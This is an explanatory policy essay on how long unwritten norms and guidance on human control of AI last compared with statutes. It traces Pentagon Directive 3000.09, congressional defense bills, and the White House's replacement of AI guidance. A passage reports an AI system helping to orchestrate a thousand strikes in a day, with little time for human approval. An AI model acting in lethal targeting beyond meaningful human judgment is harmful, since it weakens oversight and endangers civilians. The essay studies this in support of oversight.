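# How long unwritten safety norms and non-binding guidance on human control of AI last, compared with binding rules

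## Norms, guidance and binding rules, and who can change each

On June 5, 2026, President Donald Trump withdrew the US government's framework for using artificial intelligence (AI) in national security. The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) "rescinds and replaces National Security Memorandum-25 and associated guidance." No legislature or court had to approve the change.

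Human control of AI means the arrangements by which people decide what an AI system may do, watch what it does, and stop it if necessary. Law secures some of these arrangements, but much of the rest depends on norms and non-binding policies that one leader can often change. An uncodified norm is a practice that members of an organization expect of one another but no enforceable text requires. Guidance is a written government policy, such as a memorandum or directive, that its issuer can withdraw without new legislation and that outsiders usually cannot enforce in court. Soft law is the wider term for written commitments or standards that carry no direct legal penalty, including the policies companies publish about themselves. A binding rule is a statute, regulation, contract or court order whose breach has legal consequences. Codification turns a norm or a piece of guidance into a binding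 rule, and rescission is the formal withdrawal of guidance or an order.

Judging how durable a norm, guideline or binding rule is requires knowing who could change it, what pressure it faced, whether its text survived, and whether people kept following it.

### Who holds the pen

| Form of rule | Who can change it | Procedure and notice | Who can enforce it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unwritten practice | Whoever has the standing to stop following it | None | Colleagues, by objecting |
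| Published company policy | The company's leadership | Whatever the company sets for itself | Mostly the company; outsiders can complain or take their business elsewhere |
| Government guidance | The issuer, its superiors or its successors | Usually no advance notice | Superiors inside government; courts only sometimes |
| Contract | The parties together, or one alone if a clause allows it | Whatever the contract provides | The parties, in court |
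| Regulation | The agency, or Congress by legislation | Public notice, comments, a reasoned response and a delay, unless an exception applies | The agency, and courts when affected people sue |
| Statute | Congress and the president, or two-thirds of each chamber over a veto | Public votes in both chambers | Agencies, prosecutors and courts, depending on the statute |

For US federal rules, the biggest step in the table is from guidance to regulation. The Administrative Procedure Act of 1946, the statute on how federal agencies make rules, exempts guidance from public comment and from any waiting period. Agencies can therefore issue and revoke it faster and with less outside involvement, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Agency Use of Guidance Documents* (2021). Presidents have also reversed each other's requirements for issuing guidance. George W. Bush ordered a review process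 for significant guidance in 2007, Barack Obama revoked the order, Trump brought back similar requirements in 2019, and Joe Biden revoked those on his first day in office. By then, some agencies had put Trump's requirements into regulations through public notice and comment. One of them, the Department of Energy, sought public comment again before rescinding its regulation.

An executive order can have the force of law if it rests on a power that the Constitution or Congress gave the president (Richards, 2021, *Executive Orders*). A later president can generally revoke it, so a rule can be fully binding while it lasts and still be easy to remove.

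Contracts bind both sides, though often unequally. In its June memorandum, the White House told agency heads to end contracts, "for default or for convenience", with companies that repeatedly act against its AI policies. Termination for convenience lets the government end a contract even if the supplier has not breached it.

Repealing a regulation takes the same process as making one. The agency publishes a proposal, takes comments, answers the significant ones, and normally waits at least 30 days after publication before the change takes effect. Anyone who thinks the agency skipped a step can go to court. There are exceptions for military and foreign affairs functions, government contracts, and general statements of policy. A regulation on how the armed forces use AI could fall within the military exception, which would make it easier to undo. Agencies can also claim "good cause" to skip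 prior comment, typically in an emergency. Agencies issued 1,177 major rules between January 2013 and January 2025, according to *Federal Rulemaking* (2026) by the Government Accountability Office, which audits the government for Congress. They issued 128 of those without first publishing a proposal, including 55 in response to the COVID-19 pandemic.

Agencies have since used the exceptions more widely. *Evading Notice and Comment in the Second Trump Administration* (Hart-Curran and Kranz, 2026) describes agencies stretching them to deregulate quickly, often with immediate legal effect, before a court can review the change. Courts have sometimes rejected this. When the Justice Department changed the rules for immigration appeals without prior public comment in February 2026, a federal district court struck down the parts that it found no exception covered, and the government appealed.

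In 1971 the federal health department promised to seek public comment even where the law exempted it from doing so. In 1982 it proposed writing that promise into its regulations but, according to GAO, never did, so the promise remained a norm. It lasted through nine changes of president. In March 2025, soon after the tenth, the department reversed it, saying that obligations beyond the statute were costly and reduced its flexibility.

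### Why a written rule may not bind

*The Concept of Legalization* (Abbott, Keohane and colleagues, 2000) sorts such cases by placing each rule on three scales. The paper is about international agreements, but the scheme carries over to domestic rules. Obligation is the extent to which the rule legally binds an actor and subjects the actor's conduct to the scrutiny of a legal system. Precision is how unambiguously the rule defines what it requires, permits or forbids. Delegation is how much authority third parties, such as courts, have to interpret and apply the rule, settle disputes about it, and possibly make further rules.

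Whether a rule is binding, how precise it is, and how much authority it delegates can vary independently. The Helsinki Final Act of 1975, an East–West accord on security and cooperation, was moderately precise but explicitly not binding. The 1985 Vienna Convention on the ozone layer was binding, but most of its commitments were too general to enforce. The 1963 treaty banning most nuclear tests is both binding and precise, but it delegates almost no authority, and any party may withdraw if it decides for itself that extraordinary events have jeopardized its supreme interests. Abbott and colleagues point out that a non-binding declaration could have exactly the same content as a treaty or a statute.

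A rule can therefore be written down without being binding. An AI company's safety framework is its published policy on which dangerous capabilities it tests for and what it will do if it finds them. The framework can be precise, with exact thresholds, but the company remains free to rewrite it and no outside body has authority to apply it. The Pentagon's directive on autonomous weapons is a binding order within the department, but its standard of "appropriate levels of human judgment" leaves a good deal to interpretation.

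Vagueness does the most damage when little authority to interpret the rules is delegated to a court or similar body. A court can turn a loose phrase like "due care" into detailed precedent. Without such a body, the people a rule governs usually end up interpreting it themselves. A vague rule can still be stricter than a precise one. Drivers who normally go 50 miles an hour, and who take "drive slowly" to mean 10 less than usual, will go slower under that instruction than under a 55-mile-an-hour limit.

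### Text and practice

Abbott and colleagues deliberately left compliance out of their definition. Otherwise, nobody could use it to test whether legal form makes people comply. Tracking rules over time requires a similar separation between text and practice. A rule survives in text while it is officially in force, and in practice while people still follow it, whatever has happened to the text.

A rule can remain officially in force without being followed. President John F. Kennedy's 1962 order on preparing executive orders, which sends drafts through the budget office and the attorney general, is still the official procedure. But it sets no consequence for skipping those steps, and Richards notes that presidents have issued significant orders without them. Orders can also stay on the books for decades after they fall out of use. In 1986 the Reagan administration revoked more than 360 executive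 orders at once, describing them all as obsolete or inactive.

A rule's effects can also outlast the rule. Biden paused construction of the wall on the Mexican border in 2021, but the sections built under Trump remained. *Executive action that lasts* (Lowande and Poznansky, 2024) starts from that example and examines nearly 6,500 executive orders issued between 1937 and January 2021. Presidents eventually revoked 21% of the orders that directly moved, released or earmarked government property or staff, compared with 30% of the others. A norm requiring human approval before a machine acts seems to be the kind that is easier to reverse, unless someone has built it into equipment or training.

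### Two pressures, with numbers

When leadership changes, a rule passes to someone who did not choose it. Competition makes the rule harder to keep, because rivals gain by doing without it. The two pressures often occur together. The White House blamed previous administrations' "undue bureaucracy" for slow adoption of AI, and also cited competitors who deploy it with little regard for human oversight. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth had already made the competitive case more bluntly in a January 2026 strategy memo that included the line "speed wins". In *The NDAA*, Basumallik, Jumper and Arnold (2026) contrast that line with Congress's instruction to weigh speed against security risks.

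Two small models help to show how the pressures work. Both are illustrative, with made-up numbers.

Suppose one leader controls a norm, and each new leader drops it with probability 0.3. The norm survives one succession with probability 0.7 and four with probability 0.7⁴, about 0.24. Now suppose a rule can be dropped only if three bodies agree, such as a president and two chambers of a legislature, and that in each round each body agrees with probability 0.3, independently of the others. All three agree with probability 0.3³, or 0.027, so the rule survives four rounds with probability (1 − 0.027)⁴, about 0.90.

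Most of that gain depends on the assumption that the three bodies decide independently. One election can give the same party control of all three, and one crisis can alarm all of them in the same week. Suppose each chamber agrees to repeal the rule with probability 0.8 once the president wants it gone. The chance of repeal in each round rises to 0.3 × 0.8 × 0.8, or 0.192, and the chance that the rule survives four rounds falls to about 0.43. If the three always act together, the chance of survival falls back to 0.24.

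The model also tracks only whether a rule's text survives, not whether the rule is enforced. A new leader can quietly stop enforcing a rule without anyone's consent. If each new leader does so with probability 0.2, the chance that the rule is still both in force and enforced after four successions is about 0.37, even with three fully independent bodies guarding the text. There is also a selection effect, because a rule that three bodies agreed to adopt probably had wide support to begin with. Statutes therefore do not last only because they are hard to repeal.

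A 0.3 chance of revocation at each change of president is too high for an ordinary executive order. Lowande and Poznansky put the baseline chance of revocation in the following presidential term at 11%, with about 4.5 percentage points more when the next president comes from the opposing party. They also find that presidents never revoked 74% of non-ceremonial orders. At 11% per term, an order would have a 63% chance of surviving four terms. The health department's 1971 promise also suggests that 0.3 is too high, because it outlasted nine changes of president and would have had only about a 4% chance of doing so at that rate. But successors have little reason to revoke many executive orders. A contested restraint on a military technology is a likelier target, and 0.3 may not be far off for it.

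The second model concerns competition. A firm keeps a costly norm as long as

cost of the norm < chance that others notice a breach × loss that follows.

Suppose keeping a person in charge of certain decisions costs a firm $10 million a year. If the firm stopped, there is a 20% chance that customers or the press would find out, and the scandal would cost it $100 million. The expected loss is $20 million, so the firm keeps the norm. Then a rival drops the same norm, sells a faster product, and takes business worth $15 million a year. Keeping the norm now costs $25 million, so the firm drops it too, though no one there has changed their mind about safety. The rival's move may also reduce the expected loss from dropping the norm, because a breach shocks people less once it is common. If the scandal would now cost only $60 million, the expected loss falls to $12 million.

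A binding rule can change every term in the firm's calculation. It can bring inspectors, who raise the chance of detection, and fines, which raise the loss. Guzman (2003) makes this argument about states, saying that formal treaty status, mandatory dispute settlement and monitoring each increase what a state loses by breaking an agreement. If the rule also binds the rival, the firm no longer loses $15 million by behaving well. I would not rely on binding status alone, however, because a statute with no inspectors and a $1 million fine would add only $200,000 to the firm's expected loss, far too little to change its decision.

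### The case for leaving rules soft, and the case for codifying them

People who prefer soft law point to how fast AI changes. An agency can issue guidance as soon as it is drafted and correct it when the facts change. Biden's Labor Department gave this reason in 2021 for scrapping its own rule on guidance, which it said deprived it of "necessary flexibility". Statutes take longer. In its defense bill for fiscal year 2026, Congress ordered the Pentagon to build a framework for assessing AI models, but the framework is not due until June 2027, and the first assessments of major systems are not due until January 2028. Companies release new frontier models many times a year.

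Another argument is that experts should set the details. In that same provision, Congress set no performance thresholds and left them to a team of Pentagon technology officials. Basumallik and colleagues find this understandable, since standards written into legislation can become outdated and be hard to change. Soft law is also easier to agree on when the parties want different things, and Abbott and colleagues do not treat harder law as inherently better. A voluntary scheme may also be the only one available. Three days before the June memorandum, Trump signed an order setting up a voluntary framework for assessing the cyber capabilities of frontier models, according to Fudan University's *From Industry Deregulation to Security Integration* (2026).

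Some studies of private contracts suggest that coercive penalties make people less willing to keep a bargain voluntarily. Scott and Stephan explore whether the same could happen between states in *Self-Enforcing International Agreements and the Limits of Coercion*. If so, codifying a norm could weaken the habit that had sustained it.

Those who want codification see the slow procedure as a benefit. *Backdoor rulemaking*, an opinion article in the Washington Examiner, argues that notice and comment forces agencies to justify a change in public, answer criticism and consider side effects, while guidance requires none of this. It objects to guidance that burdens business, such as the 2023 revision of the government's merger guidelines. Hart-Curran and Kranz, who are worried about deregulation, defend the same procedure because it brings in scientists, states and affected communities, and because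 people can sue when an agency ignores it. Critics of guidance also complain that companies feel obliged to obey it whatever its legal status. This complaint is evidence that a non-binding rule can strongly influence what companies do, at least while its issuer still wants it obeyed.

The disagreement is hard to settle in general because the same flexibility that lets one official update a rule in a week lets the next official delete it just as quickly. Basumallik and colleagues discuss whether Congress should codify the Pentagon's directive on autonomous weapons, and suggest a compromise. They would keep a power of waiver, which is official permission to skip a rule's requirements in a particular case, and add a sunset clause, so that the statute would expire after a year or two unless Congress renewed it.

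Each device gives up some of the durability that codification adds. A waiver returns the decision to an official inside the department. A sunset clause reverses the first model's calculation, because all three bodies must now agree to keep the rule, and any one of them can end it by doing nothing. Using the same invented odds, if each body favors renewal with probability 0.7, the rule survives a renewal with probability 0.7³, or about 0.34, compared with 0.7 for a norm controlled by a single leader. Congress could improve those odds by putting the renewal in the annual defense bill, one of the few bills it treats as essential to pass every year.

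## The Pentagon's directive on autonomous weapons, 2012 to 2026

Department of Defense Directive 3000.09, "Autonomy in Weapon Systems", is the main US policy on weapons that can choose and attack targets by themselves. The Pentagon issued it on November 21, 2012, under President Obama, and it stayed in force through Trump's first term and Biden's term. The department revised it in 2023, and that revision is still the latest public version. Congress did not write the directive or vote on it. A deputy secretary of defense can sign a new version, and the secretary or the president can order one.

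The directive lasted through three changes of president, but so would about 70% of executive orders, at the 11% risk per term that Lowande and Poznansky found. It faced a harder test in 2026, when the White House ordered an update while the Pentagon's leaders were calling for speed.

### How the directive works

The 2012 directive defined an autonomous weapon system as one that, once switched on, can choose and attack targets "without further intervention by a human operator", as the Federation of American Scientists reported at the time. A semi-autonomous weapon, such as a homing missile, attacks only targets that a person has selected. The directive's stated purpose was to make failures that lead to "unintended engagements" less likely and less harmful. It listed possible causes of such failures, including human error, bad code and enemy cyberattacks. The directive was therefore largely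 a safety procedure for machines that might malfunction, and it did not promise that a person would approve every shot.

The directive's central standard is that commanders and operators must be able to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". Kelley Sayler of the Congressional Research Service, whom Basumallik and colleagues cite, explains that this means broader human involvement in deciding how, when, where and why to use the weapon, not manual control of it. A person might assess the surroundings and decide to deploy the weapon, which can then operate autonomously.

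Suppose a commander sends 20 armed drones to destroy radar trucks in a ten-mile square over two hours. The commander has checked the area for civilians, knows how reliably the drones can tell a radar truck from a delivery van, and sets the boundaries and the time limit. The drones then find and strike eight trucks without further instructions. On Sayler's reading, one human decision could cover all eight strikes. A human in the loop, meaning a person who must approve each action before the machine takes it, would have to give eight approvals.

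The directive backs up this standard with two senior reviews. The under secretary for policy, the under secretary for research and engineering, and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff must approve a weapon before formal development begins. Before the armed forces field it, the under secretary for policy and the vice chairman must approve it again, along with the under secretary for acquisition and sustainment. The second review gives officials a chance to stop a weapon that seemed sound as a proposal but behaved badly in tests.

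Michael Horowitz, the Pentagon official who presented the 2023 revision, said that it does not cover science and technology work, according to Breaking Defense. A laboratory can therefore experiment with an autonomous weapon before anyone has to ask the three officials for approval.

Some finished weapons are also exempt from senior review, which applies only to autonomous weapons that "do not meet specific exemptions", according to DoD ManTech, the department's manufacturing technology program. Semi-autonomous weapons, which include most guided missiles, are exempt. So are weapons that defend crewed ships, vehicles and bases against sudden or massed attacks, if an operator supervises them and they fire only at objects such as incoming missiles. A ship's crew may have only seconds to stop a missile, and the ship could be sunk if someone had to approve each shot. The 2023 revision added a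 similar exemption for weapons that defend deployed uncrewed vehicles. The last exemption is for non-lethal, non-kinetic attacks on equipment, such as jamming. Senior officials therefore review, roughly, weapons that search for targets and weapons that can select people as targets.

The deputy secretary of defense can waive the reviews even for those weapons in cases of "urgent military need", if any of the reviewing officials requests it. The deputy secretary can also revise the directive itself, as Hicks did in 2023 when she held that office.

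### The 2023 revision and its critics

An internal Pentagon rule requires the department to reissue, update or cancel each directive every ten years. The rule works like a weak sunset clause, because only the department itself has to agree to renewal. The 2023 release came two months after the directive's tenth anniversary, and Horowitz told reporters that it "was driven by the timelines of DoD bureaucracy". The department also cited changes within its own organization and in the world over the decade.

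Hicks signed the new version on January 25, 2023, and it took effect that day. It was the first major update since 2012 and set up a working group to help with the senior reviews, as DefenseScoop (2023) reported. In remarks carried by Breaking Defense (2023), Horowitz called the revision "not a major policy change" and added that the directive "does not prohibit the development of any particular weapon system."

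Human Rights Watch (2023) agreed that the revision had not radically changed the policy, and criticized it for that. The organization, which campaigns for a treaty on autonomous weapons, accepted that the Pentagon was serious about having a process but called the directive an inadequate response to the ethical, legal, accountability and security risks. It objected to the vagueness of "appropriate levels of human judgment", which leaves the department to decide what is appropriate each time. It also objected that the directive now says weapons "will" be designed to allow human judgment, instead of "shall" as in 2012.

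The Pentagon responded that the new wording clarified the old policy. Horowitz described the edits as "relatively minor clarifications and refinements", intended to give people inside and outside the Pentagon the same understanding. I think the Pentagon has the better case on the verb, because military orders routinely use "will" to impose duties. The complaint about vagueness is much stronger, because no court is likely to hear an outsider's claim that a particular weapon allowed too little human judgment.

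### A human "always in the loop"

Pentagon officials describe a stricter requirement than the directive contains. In the summer of 2026, a Defense Department official told reporters that the military follows law and policy, which includes keeping a human "always in the loop for critical operational decisions," and that under the directive "a human operator has always been in the loop" when the military uses autonomous capabilities. NOTUS, a Washington news outlet, reported both remarks in *The U.S. Military’s AI Policy Is Up For Debate*.

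The directive contains no such requirement. It defines an autonomous weapon as one that strikes targets without further human action. If a person approved every strike, the department would have no autonomous weapons to send through senior review. The official may have used "in the loop" more loosely, to mean that a person decides to launch the weapon and answers for the result. The word "critical" also allows for decisions that nobody has to approve.

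Human approval of each strike is therefore an unwritten norm, at least for weapons that have passed the reviews. Commanders may keep to it out of training, caution or distrust of the weapons. If they stopped, they would not necessarily breach the directive, and no one would have to announce a change of policy. The official's statement is some evidence that the norm still has force, since officials evidently think they should claim to follow it, but it is weak evidence of what commanders do in the field.

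Much of the military's current use of AI is also in software that picks out targets for people to strike, and the directive's weapons reviews do not readily apply to it. According to NOTUS, Anthropic's Claude reportedly helped orchestrate 1,000 attacks in the first 24 hours of Operation Epic Fury, the US campaign against Iran, an average of one every 86 seconds. Many people work on such a campaign at once, so this rate does not establish that anyone approved targets without looking, but each approval might get little time if the number of staff did not grow with the number of targets.

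A person who approves a strike can also make a mistake if the target information is wrong. Early in the same war, US forces mistakenly struck a girls' school that they had labeled as a military facility, reportedly because their data was out of date.

*Defining Autonomy*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS) in Washington, proposes treating targeting software as a weapon system in its own right. This software combines sensor feeds, selects targets, and decides when and what to strike. If the Pentagon adopted that definition, far more of its AI would need senior review. Tan (2026), in *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul*, prefers a more limited update but also considers the lack of agreement on what "autonomous weapons" means a serious gap.

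### Speed, and an order to rewrite

In his strategy memo of January 9, 2026, which included the line "speed wins", Hegseth wrote that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment." Alignment here is how closely an AI system's behavior matches what people intend. The memo called for an "AI-first" force across all parts of the military. It left the directive's text unchanged, but it changed the context in which officials apply it. A senior review protects people mainly by delaying a weapon until the reviewers are satisfied, and the secretary had now told them that delay was the greater danger.

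Trump's June 5 memorandum on AI in national security, which also replaced Biden's framework, gave Hegseth 90 days, until September 3, to update the directive and required him to review it every year after that. The stated reasons were the rapid growth of AI capabilities and the need for AI systems that "respect the chain of command and operational authorities." That phrase could refer equally to keeping software under human commanders or to suppliers who want a say in how the military uses their products, a dispute in which the directive had already come up that year.

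A yearly review could be good for safety, because a ten-year cycle is far too slow for AI. But it also creates ten chances per decade to weaken the policy instead of one. If each review had a 5% chance of seriously weakening the policy, a figure invented for illustration, the chance of at least one serious weakening in a decade would be about 40%. A review can also tighten the policy, and which outcome is more likely depends on who conducts it.

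Several Democrats in Congress feared that the Pentagon would loosen its rules. Senator Ruben Gallego of Arizona wrote to Hegseth asking what the department was considering, and told NOTUS that he had not yet heard back. He worried that taking people out of decisions to kill would make it easier to go to war.

No updated directive appears to be public as of early December 2026, three months after the deadline. The Pentagon may have missed it, or may have finished a revision without releasing it. The 2012 and 2023 versions were both public, so withholding a revision would depart from past practice.

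On September 30, with the update still outstanding, Hegseth announced an Autonomous Warfare Command to speed the adoption of autonomous and robotic systems across the armed forces. Vincent (2026), in *U.S. creates new Autonomous Warfare Command to fuse and enhance military drone*, reported a target date of October 1, 2027, for the command. Hegseth said Ukraine had shown the need for a system built to adapt, and he promised to move decisions and money closer to frontline units.

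A new combatant command needs authorization from Congress. On November 30 the two officials preparing the Autonomous Warfare Command, Owen West and Max Strasiser, sent senior leaders a one-page memo. It set deadlines of December 31 for conferring with Congress and January 7 for sending the president a nominee for commander. If Congress did not pass legislation, West and Strasiser wrote, the secretary "can delegate available authorities as necessary." Vincent (2026), in *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command*, also quoted the command's approved mission, which does not mention human judgment and is about building cheap uncrewed systems quickly and in large numbers and "winning the cost exchange".

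None of this repeals the directive. But if the command brought forward 30 new autonomous weapons a year, and three officials each had to approve every weapon twice, they would have to give 180 approvals a year. The easy ways to reduce that workload would be to review each weapon less carefully, argue that more of them are exempt, or grant more waivers. All of these could weaken the directive in practice without changing its text.

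### What Congress has put into law

Congress has used the annual defense acts to increase its oversight of the directive. The act for fiscal year 2024 requires the Pentagon to brief the defense committees on any change to the directive, and the reasons for it, within 30 days. The act for fiscal year 2025 added a requirement for annual reports through 2029 on the approval and deployment of lethal autonomous weapons, including those that received a waiver.

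Section 1061 of the act for fiscal year 2026 requires the Pentagon to notify the committees of each waiver in writing within 30 days. The notice must explain why the Pentagon granted the waiver, describe the weapon or technology, and estimate how long the waiver will last. It must be unclassified, though it can have a classified annex. The text, available in AGORA, a database of AI laws and policies, adds section 130g to the part of the US Code on the armed forces. Biden signed the first two of these acts and Trump signed the third, so the series has continued through one change of administration.

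All three provisions concern information: they make it harder to weaken the directive without anyone in Congress knowing, but do not change who has the power to weaken it. If Hegseth signed a revision on September 3, the committees were due a briefing by October 3, but the public was not due one. If he abolished senior review, the 2024 provision would still require a briefing, but there might be no more waivers of that review to report.

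A smaller problem, which Basumallik and colleagues point out, is that section 1061 does not require a new notice when a waiver runs past its expected end. They suggest requiring one, along with regular updates on waivers that have no end date. Without these changes, the Pentagon could report an urgent exception once and keep it for years.

Binding deadlines do not guarantee visible compliance either. The 2026 act also ordered the Pentagon to set up a steering committee on advanced AI by April 1, 2026, and to report by the end of January 2027. The committee's work includes guardrails "to maintain appropriate human decision-making". As of June 30, 2026, no public material showed whether the committee existed. Congress had not required the Pentagon to announce it, so it may well have existed by then. The act gave the committee no dedicated staff or budget.

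Lawmakers disagree more about how detailed the written rules on human judgment should be than about whether human judgment is needed. Senator Mike Rounds, a South Dakota Republican, told NOTUS that when someone makes AI policy, "six months later it's outdated". He also wanted the discussion to consider what adversaries are about to bring to the battlefield.

Horowitz, who had led the 2023 revision under Biden, was less worried about the directive becoming outdated. He said he and his colleagues had drafted it to adapt to new technology, and he expected the military to insist on reliable weapons whatever the update contained. But he saw an opening for Congress to put into law "the centrality of the human" in decisions to use force.

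The two views are more compatible than they first seem. A standard that names no technology can last for decades, and the human judgment standard has lasted since 2012. Its scope has aged, because Horowitz and his colleagues limited it to weapons before language models were helping to choose targets. That suggests putting the human role in a statute and leaving definitions and test methods to documents that officials can revise quickly. The military's interest in reliability, which Horowitz trusts, addresses only part of the problem, because a weapon can reliably hit the targets its software selects without anyone exercising judgment over the selection.

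### The House and Senate texts for 2027

For fiscal year 2027, both chambers went beyond reporting requirements. Field (2026), in *Reading through the Lines of the FY2027 NDAA*, interprets the two bills as checks on the Pentagon's power to set policy, after a year of public friction with Congress. The House bill would require the Pentagon to update its autonomous-weapons policy, including the directive, within a year of enactment. The Senate Armed Services Committee wrote much of the policy itself in the draft it finished on June 10.

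| Subject | House text | Senate committee text |
|---|---|---|
| Basic approach | Orders the Pentagon to update its policy and lists things the update must include | Sets detailed standards in the statute |
| Human role | Preserve "existing human command responsibility" | "Appropriate levels of human judgment" and "ultimate human responsibility" |
| Who answers for the use of force | Procedures to identify the people who authorize, supervise and terminate it | Records of the data and logic behind target selection |
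| Stopping a weapon | Identify the person responsible | Build in ways to intervene or terminate, and fail-safes for manual control |
| Senior review | Remains in the directive | Becomes a legal requirement |
| Waiver | Remains in the directive unless the update removes it | Not directly addressed |

The House version should let investigators find out who decided on a strike. A secretary of defense would still write most of the rule, and could presumably change it again after meeting the one-year deadline. The Senate version would remove that freedom on many points. The systems it covers would also have to allow human supervision, give their controllers adequate monitoring data, and comply with the law of armed conflict and the rules of engagement.

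The bill would require the Pentagon to log failures, unintended behavior and near misses, and to share details of its safety testing with Congress. It would also bar AI from any decision to launch a nuclear weapon. Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026) describes these provisions as an attempt to spell out a standard that had not been clearly defined, but NOTUS found that the bill still does not describe what human judgment would look like.

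Both descriptions are fair. The Senate committee specified what equipment a weapon must have, but not how often a person must use it. A drone could have a stop button, a live video feed and a complete log, and still choose its own targets. So even the stricter of the two texts would leave human approval of each strike to custom.

The bill would also require the Pentagon's office of operational testing to check that these weapons work against enemies who adapt, but the administration's budget request for the same year would cut that office's funding by two-thirds. Congress could therefore assign the office this duty and still leave it with too few testers to carry it out.

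Basumallik and colleagues say it is unclear whether the existing waiver process would survive the Senate's standards. A deputy secretary cannot normally waive a statute by citing an internal directive, so the Senate's silence on waivers could end the power to grant them in urgent cases. It could also lead to a long legal dispute over which requirements are statutory. Congress would do better to settle the question in the legislation, whichever way it decides.

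The Senate provisions had support from both parties. They largely follow a bill from two Democrats, Jack Reed and Chris Coons, and the committee's Republican majority accepted them into its base text. O'Shaughnessy and Oyer (2026) reported in *Sen. Kelly amendment in defense bill would ensure ‘ultimate human responsibility’* that the provisions also draw on a proposal from Mark Kelly, another Democrat, who aimed to keep people in authority over lethal force. The same draft urges the Pentagon to "maximize uses" of autonomous systems and AI, so the agreement did not extend to slowing the technology down. The draft also proposed a robotics command more than three months before Hegseth announced his own.

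By mid-October the full House had passed its 2027 defense authorization bill, while the Senate text under consideration was still the committee's version, according to Cooper and Burke's *Important Asia Provisions in the House and Senate 2027 National Defense Authorization* (2026). In *Congress Should Put Commonsense Guardrails on Military Use of AI*, the Center for American Progress, a liberal think tank, urged Congress to use the authorization act to protect safety, ethics and the Pentagon's legal obligations.

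The House Armed Services Committee released the final version of the *Michael D. Rogers National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026) on December 8, according to *HASC Releases Final FY2027 NDAA* (Smith, 2026). The bill still needed votes in both chambers and the president's signature. It is not yet clear which of the autonomous-weapons clauses survived the negotiations. If neither chamber's clauses did, the law on Directive 3000.09 will still consist mostly of requirements to inform Congress about it.

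## White House AI guidance withdrawn by a new administration

The AI guidance that Biden's White House wrote for the rest of the government did not survive the next change of president, though Directive 3000.09 has survived three. Biden signed Executive Order 14110, his main order on AI, on October 30, 2023. It led to two sets of detailed guidance, one for civilian agencies and one for national security. By June 2026 Trump and his officials had withdrawn the order and both sets.

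Civilian agencies got a replacement the same day the old rules were withdrawn, and it kept most of those rules. National security agencies got about a page of principles and a promise that rules would follow.

### The civilian memo and its replacement

Order 14110 directed agencies on how to manage their own use of AI. It also required developers of the most powerful models to report their safety tests to the government, under the Defense Production Act, a Korean War statute on industrial mobilization. The Commerce Department proposed a regulation on those reports in September 2024 but had not finished it when Biden left office. Trump revoked the order on January 20, 2025, his first day back in office, less than 15 months after Biden signed it.

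Revoking the order did not automatically cancel the guidance issued under it. The main document for civilian agencies was memo M-24-10, *Advancing Governance, Innovation, and Risk Management for Agency Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2024). It came from the Office of Management and Budget (OMB), the president's budget office, which also sets management rules for other agencies. OMB had prepared the memo more openly than is required for guidance. It published a draft, took comments for about five weeks, and received roughly 200, according to its *Guidance on Advancing Governance, Innovation, and Risk Management for Agency Use* (2024).

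Three days after revoking Order 14110, Trump signed Order 14179, which gave OMB 60 days to revise memo M-24-10. OMB's new director, Russell Vought, took 70 days to rescind the memo and replace it with M-25-21, *Accelerating Federal Use of AI through Innovation, Governance, and Public Trust* (Vought, 2025).

The AI in Government Act of 2020 requires OMB to issue a memo on agencies' use of AI, so Vought could not have scrapped the old memo without replacing it. Congress left most of the memo's contents to OMB. Agencies must also publish plans for complying with the memo every two years until 2036, and the Advancing American AI Act requires most of them to keep inventories of their AI uses. According to the law firm HWG (2025), the arrangements that Vought kept included the inventories, the compliance plans and the chief AI officer in each agency.

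### What the new memo kept

M-24-10 set minimum practices for AI that could affect people's safety or rights. Vought merged the two categories into one, "high-impact" AI. This category covers AI whose output is a principal basis for decisions that significantly affect matters such as health, liberty, benefits or critical infrastructure.

| Subject | M-24-10 (March 2024) | M-25-21 (April 2025) |
|---|---|---|
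| Deadline | December 1, 2024, with extensions of up to a year | April 3, 2026 |
| Impact assessment | Required; no use unless benefits meaningfully outweigh risks | Required; adds a cost analysis and the signature of the official accepting the risk |
| Testing | In a real-world context, before use | Before use, reflecting expected real-world outcomes |
| Independent review | By someone not directly involved in development | By someone inside the agency not involved in development |
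| Human oversight | Agencies must identify decisions that AI may not make without additional human oversight | Oversight "suitable for high-impact use cases" |
| Appeal to a person | For AI affecting rights, where practicable | For all high-impact AI, "when appropriate" |
| Notice of an adverse AI decision | Required, with exceptions | No such requirement |
| Choosing a human instead | Required where practicable | Only in pilot programs, when possible |
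| Discrimination | Test for disparities, reduce them, monitor them | No separate practice; the impact assessment covers planned remedies |
| Waiver | Chief AI officer, in writing, with a report to OMB within 30 days | Almost the same wording |
| Pilot programs | No general exemption in real-world conditions | Exempt if small, short and certified |

M-24-10 contained 15 practices, nine for all covered AI and six more for AI affecting rights. M-25-21 contains seven, but much of the drop comes from merging practices. Ten of the 15 survived in some form. The other five are no longer separate practices: public notice in plain language, fairness assessment, monitoring for discrimination, notice to people harmed by a decision, and the right to opt out. A similar comparison by the law firm Covington, *OMB Issues First Trump 2.0-Era Requirements* (2025), also found the fairness, notice and opt-out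 duties missing.

Dropping the notice requirement weakens the human review that M-25-21 kept. Suppose software at a benefits agency flags a payment as fraudulent and the agency stops the payment. Under M-24-10, the agency generally had to tell the recipient that AI had led to the decision and how to contest it. Under M-25-21, the agency must still offer human review when appropriate, but it need not mention the AI. A recipient who doesn't know that software made the judgment is less likely to ask a person to check it.

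The change in human oversight is easier to miss because both memos use nearly the same heading. M-24-10 required agencies to identify the actions that their AI software could not take without extra human involvement. If a person could not step in quickly enough, the agency had to build in a fail-safe. M-25-21 calls for suitable oversight but does not require agencies to identify those actions, and it requires a fail-safe only "when practicable and consistent with existing agency practices." An agency that has not been building fail-safes could read that as permission to continue without them.

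Vought also made it easier to take a system out of the rules altogether. Both memos list uses that officials should presume are covered, such as medical diagnosis and the identification of criminal suspects. Under M-24-10, only the chief AI officer could decide that a listed use was not covered, after a documented risk assessment. Under M-25-21, another appropriate official can decide this and notify the chief AI officer in writing, although the chief AI officer can reverse the decision.

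The White House also recast chief AI officers as "change agents and AI advocates", according to a fact sheet quoted by MeriTalk, a government technology news site. They can still grant waivers, so the same officials are now responsible for both promoting adoption and deciding on exceptions.

### Agencies at the 2026 deadline

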